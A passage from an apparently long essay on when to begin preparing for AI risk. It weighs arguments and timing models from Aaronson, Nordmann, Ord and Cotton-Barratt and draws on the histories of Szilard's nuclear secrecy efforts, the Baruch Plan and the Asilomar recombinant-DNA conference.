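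Aaronson explained the change in slides for a May 2023 talk. He argued in *Reform AI Alignment* (Aaronson, 2023) that scientists generally need either empirical data or a clear mathematical theory, because they need "something external to yourself that can tell you when you're wrong". He thought AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) had neither until very recently. He still did not accept Yudkowsky's expectation of disaster, as he made clear in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*.

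His 2008 forecast of "centuries or millennia" now looks badly wrong. By the early 2020s he regarded it as settled that AI would transform civilisation at least as much as the internet had, and the growth in AI's abilities since then has made the forecast very hard to defend. His decision to work on something else looks better, because he became an expert in a neighbouring subject and could start on concrete projects within months of joining a safety team. His case shows that a capable person could wait and still do useful work, provided that others did not wait. If everyone had waited, he would have had no safety team to join.

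Aaronson's 2008 argument also shows the risk of relying on a forecast to decide whether to prepare. He was right that researchers had many easier questions to answer first, but he had little basis for his guess about timing. A reader who accepted both claims would have concluded that nobody alive needed to prepare.

### Should a "might" compete with present problems?

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science, thought that speculation about future technology did harm in the present. His paper *If and Then* (2007) was mainly about nanotechnology and human enhancement, but it also used AI as an example. He objected to sentences that begin with an "if" about a merely possible technology and continue with a "then" about a consequence that demands immediate attention, because they end up presenting something that might happen as something that will.

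He illustrated this with research on ageing. His example starts from the reasonable claim that if people could ever stop ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. A speaker then shortens this to the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in murder. The shorter version leaves out whether the research can succeed, which most needs checking.

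Nordmann found a similar slide in extrapolations from Moore's law. The draft minutes of one workshop reported that paralysed patients could send 2 bits a minute through a brain–computer interface in 2002 and 40 bits a minute, or about five letters, in 2006. They added that communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate.

The 2020 date does not follow from those two numbers, so somebody had to choose it. The numbers fit both steady growth and exponential growth, which give very different results. If speech runs at 150 words a minute, with six 8-bit characters a word, it needs about 7,200 bits a minute. Steady growth of 9.5 bits a minute each year would have given only 173 bits a minute by 2020, while growth by a factor of 20 every four years would have passed the speed of speech in about 2013.

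Nordmann complained more broadly that ethical concern is scarce and that people waste it on incredible futures. While ethicists debated machines that read thoughts, doctors were already implanting electrodes that changed patients' movements and moods at the flick of a switch. He thought these implants deserved the attention more. He contrasted such debates with the public response to global warming, where people first satisfied themselves that the trend was real and then looked for ways to slow it, and nobody was calling for an ethics of life under water.

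Nordmann also attacked an argument Bostrom had made about AI. In a 2006 essay, Bostrom wrote that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI rests on a big assumption that could well be false, so people should consider the possibility that such machines will exist within 50 years. Nordmann read Bostrom as inferring from the lack of certainty that both outcomes are equally likely, and compared this to creationists' demands that biologists prove evolution absolutely.

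The comparison is unfair. Bostrom did say that assuming AI is impossible or thousands of years away is at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite, which makes Nordmann's reading understandable. But Bostrom asked people only to consider the possibility, and a 10% chance would be enough to justify that. Nordmann argues more persuasively that the same case could be made for any number of inventions that nobody can prove impossible, and that ethicists cannot study them all.

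The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied to Nordmann in 2008. She thought ethicists should work on whatever does the most good, however speculative the subject. In her view, a rule against speculation would leave science without ethical guidance and exclude some of the most important ethical projects. Under ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a sufficiently terrible outcome deserves preparation even if it is very unlikely. For instance, a 1% chance of a disaster that kills everyone alive in 2008 has the same expected death toll as a disaster certain to kill nearly 70 million people.

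Roache had the better principle, but it does not by itself show that ethicists should have worked on superintelligence in 2008. Multiplying the size of a disaster by its probability gives the size of the problem, but choosing between problems also requires knowing how much an extra year of work would reduce each one. Electrodes in the brain were a smaller problem, but an ethicist could talk to the surgeons and change what they did. If a year of thought about superintelligence would have changed nothing, the size of the stakes would not have justified it.

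Later writers looked for a place for speculation between these positions. Grunwald accepted it as long as authors are clear about how well founded their claims are, but did not count it as applied ethics. Hansson, in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, repeated the warning that unrealistic scenarios can do harm by drawing attention away from urgent issues. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* defended speculation, drawing on the history of environmental ethics to argue that it lets people raise questions that might otherwise go unasked.

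Nordmann's scepticism has held up better for molecular manufacturing, another of his examples of an if-and-then, than for human-level AI by 2050. Molecular manufacturing still does not exist in 2026, while human-level AI by 2050 no longer strikes many people as incredible. His dismissals gave no way to tell the two apart in advance. He did suggest a practical test, which was to examine the visions that already guide funded research. In 2005, that test would have allowed questions about the military and financial AI systems that worried Hibbard, and about what their builders hoped to achieve.

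### Can research start before the science is ready?

Early research might be worse than useless. Yudkowsky reported, and took seriously, the objection that people who tackled Friendly AI too soon would produce "anti-science". False solutions can waste the next generation's time and give a subject a bad name. This goes further than Aaronson's complaint that early work has little value, because work with negative value does harm even if only a few people do it.

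Yudkowsky answered partly by pointing out that stars, chemistry and life had all seemed beyond science until somebody explained them. He quoted the physicist Lord Kelvin, who mistook his own puzzlement for a property of life when he declared the influence of living things on matter to be "infinitely beyond the range of any scientific inquiry".

The example shows that a mystery can have a solution, but not that people can find it by starting early. A chemist of Kelvin's time who set out to discover how genes work would have lacked X-ray crystallography, most of biochemistry and the word "gene". He would have done better to improve methods for purifying and analysing large molecules, which is roughly Aaronson's advice about easier questions.

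Yudkowsky gave the example of a medieval peasant facing tuberculosis. Problems in nature are not matched to people's abilities, so the peasant may need a cure that he has no hope of inventing. Yudkowsky concluded that if people find they cannot make progress on Friendly AI, they must become able to as fast as they can. He was right about the urgency, but the work then becomes building the knowledge and tools that progress depends on. The peasant's quickest route to a cure would be to develop lenses, glassware and the theory of germs, none of which would look to him like work on tuberculosis.

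Aaronson and Yudkowsky disagreed about dates, but both thought that something else had to come first. Aaronson was content to let it emerge from scientific research at its usual pace. Yudkowsky feared that AI would arrive before it did, so he wanted people to work on it deliberately, though without a sudden influx of money, which he distrusted.

### When is an hour of work worth most?

Two researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute later tried to explain what makes work on existential risks (threats of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) more valuable at one time than another. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) began with a reason to delay, which he called nearsightedness. The further off a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take. Someone who spends ten years on making self-improving AI safe may discover that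 another risk mattered more, that laws would have helped more than research, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. In any of these cases, she would have achieved more by doing the work later.

Ord then gave four reasons to do some things early:

- **Course setting.** If a movement is heading in the wrong direction, an early correction saves more than a late one.
- **Self-improvement.** Training, good management and political influence are worth more to people who have longer to use them.
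- **Growth.** One hour spent recruiting others might lead to a hundred hours of work later. Money can grow too, and at a few per cent a year above inflation it might buy twice as much labour after two or three decades.
- **Serial depth.** Some research has to happen in stages, like the floors of a skyscraper, and extra people cannot do the later stages first.

Ord was least sure about serial depth. The examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most, far shorter than the ten years in Yudkowsky's rule about expertise. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done immediately was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and that work on growth or direction was worth ten times as much if done early.

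Ord therefore recommended building up the field over the next decade and doing more of the specific research afterwards. He relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for an even chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent AI researchers. Anyone following this schedule strictly would have turned to specific research in about 2024, more than a year after chatbots reached a mass public. Ord did allow for exceptions, because some early research would help show whether the risk was real and would win the subject respect in universities.

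*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) developed the case for early work into a model. If AI comes soon, far fewer people will have worked on its safety than if it comes late. Extra work usually adds less when a lot has already been done, so a year of work does more if AI comes soon. Today's researchers are also the only ones who can help in that case, whereas later generations can deal with a late arrival.

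To put numbers on this, he assumed that nobody knows how hard the problem is, even to within a factor of ten or a hundred. Each doubling of the total work then adds roughly the same chance of success, whether it takes the total from 10 researcher-years to 20 or from 1,000 to 2,000. The chance of success grows with the logarithm of the total work *x*, so one more year adds an amount proportional to 1/*x*. The value of work aimed at AI arriving soon (S), relative to work aimed at AI arriving later (L), is

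*v*(S)/*v*(L) = *p*(S)/*p*(L) × *n*(S)/*n*(L) × *r*(L)/*r*(S)

Here *p* is the probability of each case, *n* is how relevant present work will be, and *r* is the total work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "later" meant the 50 years after that. The median estimates from researchers at the institute were 0.22, 1.5 and 10. Their product is 3.3, so work aimed at an early arrival came out about three times as valuable, although the researchers thought an early arrival much less likely.

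Cotton-Barratt balanced this with a second model in which work attracts more work. He assumed that the effort on each case grows exponentially, so raising the total by 1% now keeps it 1% higher from then on. Under this assumption, extra work is more valuable when less has already been done. The median estimate was that the later case had received three times as much work as the early one, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66. Work on the later case was therefore about one and a half times as valuable under this model.

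These results depend heavily on the estimates used. In the first model, the ratio is about 0.12 with the lowest estimate for every factor and 153 with the highest. Cotton-Barratt warned that switching from one person's estimates to another's might reverse the conclusion. But the direction of the effects holds. A small chance of an early arrival deserves more attention than its probability alone would justify, and a neglected field gains more from each additional person.

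He also noticed a social obstacle. If AI has a 1% chance of coming soon, it probably won't, and people will then think the chance was always zero. Few researchers want to spend twenty years on something that will probably look like a waste of time. The fear of ridicule that Hibbard and Yudkowsky described in 2005 would also have deterred them, so the number of people working on the subject was a poor guide to how many should have been.

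### An example with invented numbers

A calculation with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Suppose a dangerous technology has a 1% chance of arriving in each year after 2005. The chance that it hasn't arrived by 2035 is 0.99³⁰, or 74%.

A researcher-year spent in 2005 has 30% of its full value, because much of the effort goes into the wrong questions, but it counts no matter when the technology arrives. A researcher-year spent in 2035 has 90% of its full value, because people by then can see what they are dealing with, but it counts only if the technology has not yet arrived. The probability of that is 0.74, so the later year's expected value is 0.74 × 0.90, or 0.67. On its own, the later year is worth more than twice as much as the early one.

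Now suppose that the early year also brings people into the field, who do *g* researcher-years in 2035 that nobody would otherwise have done. The early year is the better choice if

0.30 + 0.67*g* > 0.67

which requires *g* to be more than about 0.55. One researcher in 2005 who gives the field just over half a year of additional work in 2035 has done better than a researcher who waits. That is a low bar compared with Ord's hundred hours for one. But *g* leaves out everyone who would have joined anyway, and many people did join because of the technology itself. Aaronson credited GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E 2 with changing his view of the future.

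A higher chance of early arrival lowers the bar further, because the later year is more likely to come too late.

| Chance of arrival each year | Chance of no arrival by 2035 | Value of a year's work in 2035 | Extra later work needed for 2005 to win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 74% | 0.67 | 0.55 years |
| 2% | 55% | 0.49 | 0.39 years |
| 3% | 40% | 0.36 | 0.17 years |
| 4% | 29% | 0.26 | None |

Above about 3.6% a year, the early researcher wins without recruiting anyone.

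Diminishing returns can have the same effect even if the annual chance stays at 1%. Suppose the field will have done 200 researcher-years of work if the technology arrives before 2035, and 2,000 if it arrives afterwards. On Cotton-Barratt's assumption, an extra year of work then does ten times as much good if the technology arrives early. If a year's help in the late case counts as 1, the early researcher contributes 0.26 × 0.30 × 10 in the early case and 0.74 × 0.30 in the late one, for a total of 1.00. The researcher who waits contributes 0.67. The early researcher contributes more whenever the field's total work in the late case is more than about 5.7 times its total in the early case.

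Two other changes favour waiting. The first is that early work may be worth much less than 30%. If it is worth a tenth as much as well-aimed later work, as Ord thought plausible, it keeps only 9% of its value. The early researcher must then bring in about 0.86 years of later work, or the larger total must be about 26 times the smaller. If Yudkowsky's critics were right and early work does harm, with a value of, say, −0.10, the researcher must bring in about 0.15 years of later work to offset the harm and about 1.15 to match a researcher who waits.

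The second is that a funder can invest the money instead of spending it. If money invested in 2005 buys twice as much labour in 2035, the salary for one early year pays for two later ones, together worth 1.33. In the simple version of the example, the early researcher must then bring in about 1.55 later years. This is a real argument for patience, but it applies to donors more than to researchers, who cannot save a year of their own lives for later. Also, nobody in 2035 can hire experienced people unless someone has trained them.

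The calculation compares early and late work on one problem. It doesn't show whether the same people should work on something else altogether, as Aaronson and Nordmann say, because it doesn't value quantum computing or medical ethics in the same units.

### Which work could not wait

Work is worth starting early if it will stay useful even when predictions about the technology are wrong, or if it makes later work better or more plentiful. In 2005, this was a reason to find out whether the danger was credible and what it consisted of. A few people could do this with few resources, and even a negative answer would have been useful because it would have freed them to work on other problems. This work included distinguishing the different meanings of the Singularity and asking whether self-improvement would be fast or slow, since the answer affected nearly every later plan.

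Recruiting and training researchers was also worth doing early, as long as the field didn't grow faster than newcomers could be taught. Ord warned that rapid growth can change a movement's values or make it more likely to collapse. Yudkowsky preferred a few self-motivated young researchers, which fits this warning better than a large programme would have. It also fits Cotton-Barratt's growth model, in which the first people have by far the greatest influence. One more researcher-year adds 5% to a field that has done 20 researcher-years of work, but only 0.05% to one that has done 2,000.

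Technical research is harder to judge. Researchers could reasonably start on general questions about goals and control in 2005, because those questions did not depend on how engineers would build the machine, although some of that work lasted better than the rest. Work on detailed safety mechanisms was mostly premature, because nobody knew what design they would have to fit. A little of it still made sense as insurance against an early arrival, and to show other scientists that the subject contained real problems. By Aaronson's standard, the best early projects were those that could fail visibly, such as a theorem with a checkable proof or an experiment on a simple learning program.

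Large-scale spending could wait. A donor with more money than the good researchers needed could have funded them and invested the rest.

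## What did nuclear weapons and genetic engineering teach about acting in advance?

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, worked out in 1933 how a nuclear chain reaction might release energy, twelve years before the first atomic bomb. In 1974, molecular biologists stopped some of their own experiments before anyone was harmed, and the next year they met at Asilomar in California to write safety rules. People often cite both cases as proof that scientists can see a danger early and reduce it, as Kurzweil did with Asilomar. In 2015 MIRI, the former Singularity Institute, published a study of each case by its researcher Katja Grace, who wanted to know whether the stories were true and what they implied for AI.

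Neither case clearly shows that acting decades ahead works. Szilard's earliest step achieved the least, and the biologists were dealing with experiments they could already do.

### A chain reaction without fission

Szilard had left Germany after Hitler took power and was living in London when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Neutrons carry no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, those two could cause two more reactions, then four, then eight. After 80 doublings the chain would reach about 2.4 × 10²⁴ nuclei, nearly as many as in a kilogram of uranium.

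In June 1934 Leo Szilard applied for a British patent on the chain reaction, completing the application in April 1935. He warned the government of a small but real chance of bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. The government kept the patent secret at his request, and it was not published until 1949.

The patent did not describe a bomb, and Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, concluded on The Nuclear Secrecy Blog that it hardly described a reactor either. In Szilard's main example, a carbon nucleus absorbs a pair of neutrons stuck together and releases a single one. A beryllium nucleus then absorbs that neutron and releases another pair, which restarts the cycle. Nobody had detected such pairs, and the chain would never grow because each reaction causes only one more. Szilard also considered a beryllium reaction that turns one neutron into two free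 ones, but it uses up energy instead of releasing it. He knew of no element that would release both energy and enough neutrons to make the chain grow.

The patent did not include fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus in two, which nobody discovered until the end of 1938. Wellerstein therefore thinks a reader in 1934 could reasonably have dismissed the patent as too speculative. It seems far more impressive than it was if someone today picks out only the correct parts.

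In 1935 Szilard also proposed to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share dangerous results only among themselves. Szilard expected many people to think action premature "until it will be too late to take any action", according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*. This is close to the dilemma Collingridge described 45 years later. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he had in mind. They also disliked secrecy and suspected that he wanted to make money from the patent.

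Szilard's reason for filing the patent is unclear. Weart describes it as an attempt to control how others used the idea, while Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted to interest British officials enough to pay for research. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises Grace's study, leaves the question open and adds that the patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military.

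Research into a danger can bring it closer, especially when the research consists of trying to make the dangerous thing work. Szilard wanted to fire neutrons at one element after another until he found one that would sustain a chain reaction. Physics World's *Leo Szilard* reports that he was later glad not to have begun this search in Britain, because it might have given Germany the bomb first. Enrico Fermi's group in Italy had split uranium in 1934 without realising it. If anyone had understood that result, governments would have had four more years to build weapons before the war.

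### The attempt to stop publication

Szilard had moved to New York by the time news of fission arrived there in January 1939. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended largely on how many neutrons each fission released on average, and Fermi, by then at Columbia University, doubted that there were enough. When Szilard suggested keeping the work secret, Fermi answered "Nuts!" As Szilard remembered it, both men wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and taking precautions.

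On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led a strong group in Paris. Their correspondence shows that this first approach was tentative. Szilard mentioned bombs that would be "extremely dangerous in general and particularly in the hands of certain governments", but he asked for nothing definite. He called the letter a precaution, meant to explain a cable he might send some weeks later. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot about uranium and did not mention secrecy. The French waited, received no cable, and published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

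Meanwhile the Columbia group had estimated that each fission released about two neutrons. On 15 March, as the physicists finished writing up their results, German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy, but he went along with the majority and asked the *Physical Review* to delay the papers.

Victor Weisskopf, a friend of one of Joliot's collaborators, cabled Paris on 31 March with a full plan. Authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. The plan was much like Szilard's 1935 proposal, but it also protected priority. Two leading British physicists supported it, as did a group in Washington that was also working on uranium.

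The French replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the neutrons. They were mistaken, because the report concerned a harmless kind of neutron, which the fragments of a split nucleus emit seconds later. Szilard explained the difference, but Joliot cabled back that he favoured publishing. On 22 April *Nature* printed the French estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

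Joliot had several reasons. He believed in open science. As far as he could tell, the pact was the project of two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group, so he doubted that every physicist would keep to it. His team also needed to publish discoveries to raise money for nuclear power. In a letter that April, he accepted an agreement in principle but wrote that it would have to cover every laboratory likely to take up the question.

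The French paper led scientists in Britain and Germany to alert their governments, and may have done the same in the Soviet Union. MIRI holds that it caused several powers to start nuclear weapons programmes. That probably overstates the paper's influence. The discovery of fission was already public and newspapers were discussing chain reactions, so other laboratories would have counted the neutrons soon anyway. But Weart found that only the Paris and Columbia groups were doing this kind of experiment at the time. If both had kept quiet, they might have delayed the others by some months.

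### The secrecy that held

Szilard continued to push for secrecy. In February 1940 he finished a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. That spring Fermi and a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for slowing them down inside a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret as well, but agreed after George Pegram, the senior physicist who looked after the group, made the same request.

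This may have been the most useful result of Szilard's campaign. German physicists later measured carbon themselves, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Louis Turner at Princeton also withheld a paper at Szilard's request. Without realising it, he had described the easiest route to a bomb, through the element later named plutonium.

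In June 1940 two physicists at Berkeley published the first step on that route, because they had not seen the connection with weapons. Their paper drew protests from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist who had discussed secrecy at length with Szilard, had recently joined a committee of the National Research Council. He used this position to ask journal editors to send him every paper on fission before printing it. Within a few weeks the committee controlled all American publication on the subject, without any government involvement.

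The danger was easier to believe in by then, because France was falling to Germany. Ernest Lawrence, the head of the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed the arrangement six months earlier. Breit also had advantages that Szilard had lacked. He held an official position, he could work through journal editors, who controlled what was published, and he could promise authors that their papers would eventually appear with the original dates.

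Szilard's early thinking helped indirectly. He had a plan ready when others began to worry, and he had spent more than a year persuading the people who later carried it out. Grace concluded that, judging by what people could have expected at the time, his efforts probably slowed the German project. The efforts may have made little difference in the end, because the project fell far behind for unrelated reasons.

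### The man who warned of the bomb helps to build it

Szilard's fear of a German bomb also made him want an American one. He persuaded Albert Einstein to send President Franklin Roosevelt a letter dated 2 August 1939. Physics World traces the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb, to this letter.

Wellerstein, however, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that he doubted the date of the bomb would have changed much if Szilard and Einstein had never written to Roosevelt. By his account, Roosevelt responded to the letter by setting up a small committee to coordinate research, and by 1941 the Americans had concluded that a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort. A British committee reached the opposite conclusion that year and sent a report, but the chairman of the American committee did not pass it on. A visitor from Britain then took the case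 directly to Vannevar Bush, who ran much of America's wartime research. Bush took control of the work and pushed it into production in late 1942. MIRI likewise concluded in its summary that Roosevelt's committee did not cause the later acceleration.

Even so, Szilard contributed directly to the bomb by helping Fermi build the first reactor. He still saw the danger, but if a bomb was possible and Germany might get it, the same forecast seemed to justify both keeping results from Germany and building the bomb first. He could not have known in 1939 how badly the German project would go. His case shows that an early warning does not determine how people will respond to it, because someone who believes a dangerous technology is coming anyway has a reason to develop it before a worse person does.

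### Too late to steer it

By June 1945 Germany had surrendered and the first bomb was weeks from its test. A committee of scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, wrote the Franck Report, which recommended demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The committee warned that a surprise attack would make other countries distrust the United States and start an arms race, and it thought other nations might need three or four years to overcome the American lead. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, a little over four years after the report.

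The forecast was excellent but did not change the decision. The government's scientific advisers, including Fermi, saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Szilard then organised a petition to the president, which also failed. According to the Nuclear Museum, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, looked for evidence he could use to punish Szilard. Groves wrote to Lindemann, to whom Szilard had proposed secrecy ten years before, to ask whether Szilard had revealed classified information.

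In 1945 it was far easier to predict an arms race than to prevent one. The United States had spent about $2 billion on the bomb, five times what Bush had expected, and the military was ready to use it. Szilard and his colleagues now had all the evidence he had lacked in 1935, but they were arguing against a huge organisation that was about to succeed.

Bush also foresaw an arms race, and during the war he urged the Secretary of War to consider international control of atomic energy before any other country had a bomb. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier who represented the United States, presented a plan for such control to the United Nations. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would own or control every dangerous stage of atomic energy work, starting with uranium mining. Countries that broke the rules would face punishment, and permanent members of the Security Council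 could not veto their own. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working.

The Soviet Union wanted the order reversed, with a ban on nuclear weapons first and inspection afterwards. Either order would have left one side exposed. Under the American plan, the Soviet Union would have had to open its mines and factories while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet proposal, the United States would have given up its bombs before it could check whether anyone was secretly building more. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet consent.

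The plan is the closest historical precedent for placing a powerful technology under international control, so people who work on AI governance have studied it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) uses it to examine who would support such proposals, how sincere or cynical the participants would be, and how likely they would be to misunderstand one another. A draft treaty written years in advance would not have resolved these questions in 1946, because the main obstacle was distrust between the two governments.

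### Biologists stop their own experiments

In 1972 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, joined DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, to DNA from a monkey virus that causes cancer in animals. He planned to put the combination, called recombinant DNA, into living bacteria. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, phoned Berg to object that the bacteria might spread cancer genes to people. Berg was annoyed, but he talked to colleagues and put the experiment on hold.

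At a conference in June 1973, Herbert Boyer described a much easier way to join DNA from any two organisms. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to examine the risks, and the Academy set up a committee chaired by Berg. In July 1974 the committee called for a voluntary moratorium on certain experiments, including putting genes for toxins or new kinds of antibiotic resistance into bacteria. Every laboratory complied with the moratorium, although many scientists disagreed with it.

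The Asilomar conference followed in February 1975, only twenty months after Boyer's talk. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, found no evidence that anyone had foreseen the technique long in advance. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told her that the participants spent little time on dangers that might arise five or more years later, because existing experiments kept them busy.

The scientists agreed to replace the moratorium with graded rules. They sorted experiments into four levels of precaution by estimated risk, and set aside a further class of experiments that nobody should do yet. Physical containment, such as special cabinets and sealed rooms, would keep organisms inside the laboratory. Biological containment meant using weakened strains of *E. coli* that should die if they got out. Riskier experiments needed stronger containment of both kinds.

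The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the recommendations into guidelines that laboratories had to follow to receive its funding. An advisory committee reviewed the rules and relaxed them as the research continued without accidents. The NIH has revised the guidelines nearly thirty times, and by 1995 most of these experiments needed no special permission. This was the kind of policy Collingridge recommended, because the scientists expected to be wrong about the risks and made the rules easy to correct.

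The organisers did not expect the participants to reach a consensus. On the last evening Roger Dworkin, a law professor who had asked to speak, explained what might happen to scientists and their institutions if their research harmed someone. The talk frightened many participants, and the next day a large majority approved the recommendations. Many also worried that the government would regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves.

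### Was the danger real?

The accidents the biologists feared have not happened. Researchers now know that microbes take up foreign DNA in nature all the time, so recombinant bacteria were less unusual than they seemed. Experts still disagree about whether scientists should have realised in 1975 how small the danger was.

The moratorium may still have been sensible. Many of its supporters thought a disaster unlikely, and the moratorium delayed only a limited set of experiments by a few months. The lack of accidents is therefore weak evidence against the decision, though it is no evidence that the precautions prevented anything.

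Grace also asked whether the rules would have worked against a real danger. Suppose a harmful organism escapes once a month on average and better procedures halve the rate. If the organism causes only a brief stomach ache, the procedures prevent half the harm. If a single escape would destroy civilisation, they increase the average time until disaster from one month to two. Laboratories would have to make escapes 1,200 times rarer than the original rate to extend that time to a century. One of Asilomar's main safeguards was the use of disabled bacteria, which also proved hardier than their designers expected.

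It is even less clear that the biologists would have stopped if the evidence had looked worse. Berg and others noticed that scientists tended to think their own experiments were safe but agreed that other people's might be dangerous. Pollack, whose call had started the discussion, thought he would probably have explained away his concerns if his own work had been at stake. Some participants believed on principle that nobody should ever restrict science.

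The clearest benefit of the new rules was that they forced newcomers to the field to learn basic laboratory safety. Many had no training in handling microbes, and their habits shocked more experienced colleagues. Learning this was worthwhile whether or not the original fear about recombinant DNA was justified.

### What Asilomar left out

Baltimore announced at the start of the conference that it would not discuss biological weapons or the use of the technique to alter people. He and Berg later said that keeping to scientific questions was essential to the conference's success. They felt scientists had no control over germ warfare, and they expected a debate about values to derail the discussion of laboratory hazards.

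Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, objected that the participants considered only the experiments they wanted to do. They paid little attention to companies or to deliberate misuse. This objection is serious because a rule against accidents does not stop someone who wants to cause harm. One working group did call for a treaty against military uses. Baltimore also thinks worry about engineered weapons drew attention away from natural germs, which he still considers the more promising weapons.

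The public had little say either. Many journalists attended, and Berg thinks their presence kept the meeting from looking like a secret deal. But most of the people who wrote the rules would benefit if research continued, and few experts on public health or the environment took part. The organisers wanted to avoid a vote. The participants insisted on one, but the organisers kept editing the text after it was approved. Boyer called the conference "a nightmare", and Stanley Cohen, another pioneer of the technique, said that scientists had been afraid to speak their minds. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, later banned the research temporarily, then set up its own review board, made up mostly of non-scientists.

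Companies behaved better than many had feared. The NIH rules did not bind them, yet they followed the rules more strictly than most universities did, because they had more money for safety and more to lose. But Berg believes that the prospect of profits also ended Congress's interest in banning the research.

Biologists returned to Asilomar in February 2025, fifty years after the conference, to reconsider its approach. One of the organisers, jpmarken, argues in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the 1975 meeting led people to equate containment with safety. That makes little sense for organisms designed for release, such as genetically modified crops or microbes that clean up pollution. The 1975 rules worked well for the experiments of the time, but they also shaped how people thought about later uses that the rules did not fit.

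Scientists have rarely repeated the process. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* finds at least two cases in which scientists called for a moratorium and then met to settle the issues, and several other possible cases. Grace mentions an unsuccessful attempt in stem-cell research, where the main disagreements were moral, so scientists could not settle them with technical rules.

### Money for ethics in the genome project

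The Human Genome Project funded early work on the kind of question that Asilomar had excluded. James Watson, its first director at the NIH, announced in 1988 that the project would set aside part of its budget for research on ethical, legal and social implications. The share began at about 3% and later rose to 5%. The programme started in 1990, thirteen years before researchers finished the sequence, and studied questions such as whether employers and insurers should be allowed to see people's genetic test results.

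The scientists could be confident that genetic information would become cheaper and more plentiful, even though they did not know what it would reveal. Privacy and discrimination were also familiar problems that already had laws and experts. So ethicists had specific issues to study long before the technology was ready, unlike people who wanted to write rules for superintelligent machines.

In 2008 the United States passed a law forbidding health insurers and employers to discriminate on the basis of genetic information, though it does not cover life insurance. Researchers in the programme had helped to make the case for the law, but patients' groups and members of Congress had also campaigned for one since the 1990s, so it is hard to say how much the early funding contributed. The programme could pay for studies but had no power to change what the genome project did. Congress adopted an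 idea similar to the programme in its 2003 act on nanotechnology.

### What Grace concluded about AI

Grace chose her questions after talking to Alexander Berger of GiveWell, which evaluates charities, about why work on AI risk looked unpromising to him. They settled on six features that might make an effort likely to fail. She then checked whether Asilomar had them.

| Possible reason for failure | Asilomar | AI risk, as of 2015 |
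|---|---|---|
| The problem is unlike earlier ones | Partly, since the organisms were new but the diseases and precautions were familiar | More so |
| Few leading scientists are concerned | No, although some disagreed | More so, with expert opinion mixed |
| The prediction is complicated | Yes | Yes |
| The work is useless if the prediction is wrong | Mostly, except for better laboratory safety | Partly, since some of it is basic research |
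| People get little feedback on their efforts | Yes | Yes |
| People act fifteen or more years ahead | No | Yes |

Asilomar shows that scientists can act on a risk that is speculative, complicated and hard to measure. But Grace found that the risks it addressed were "overwhelmingly immediate", so it provides almost no evidence about acting decades ahead, which was the main question in 2005.

Szilard's patent is a closer example, and AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, lists it among the efforts that fit the pattern of early action relatively well. Szilard made several correct predictions years in advance, but what he did about them in the 1930s did almost nothing to reduce the risk. His case is better evidence for having a few prepared people than for making early plans. Wellerstein similarly says that Szilard did not have to catch up in 1939, because he had been thinking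 about chain reactions for five years.

Two cases cannot show that early preparation always fails. Quiet work is also easy to miss, since historians notice a conference more readily than the conversations that led to it. Some quiet work preceded Asilomar. About a year and a half earlier, Berg had helped organise a meeting on the risks of working with tumour viruses, which covered the viruses themselves but not new organisms. In 1970 Maxine Singer, who later helped organise the 1975 conference, had invited Berg to dinner with the bioethicist Leon Kass. Kass followed up with recommendations, including writing to a journal to draw attention to ethical problems.

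Ord (2022) suggests treating the history of the atomic bomb as another traveller's account of a journey through a nearby land, rather than as a map. How closely the bomb or genetic engineering resembles AI depends on which features one compares.

### How similar is AI?

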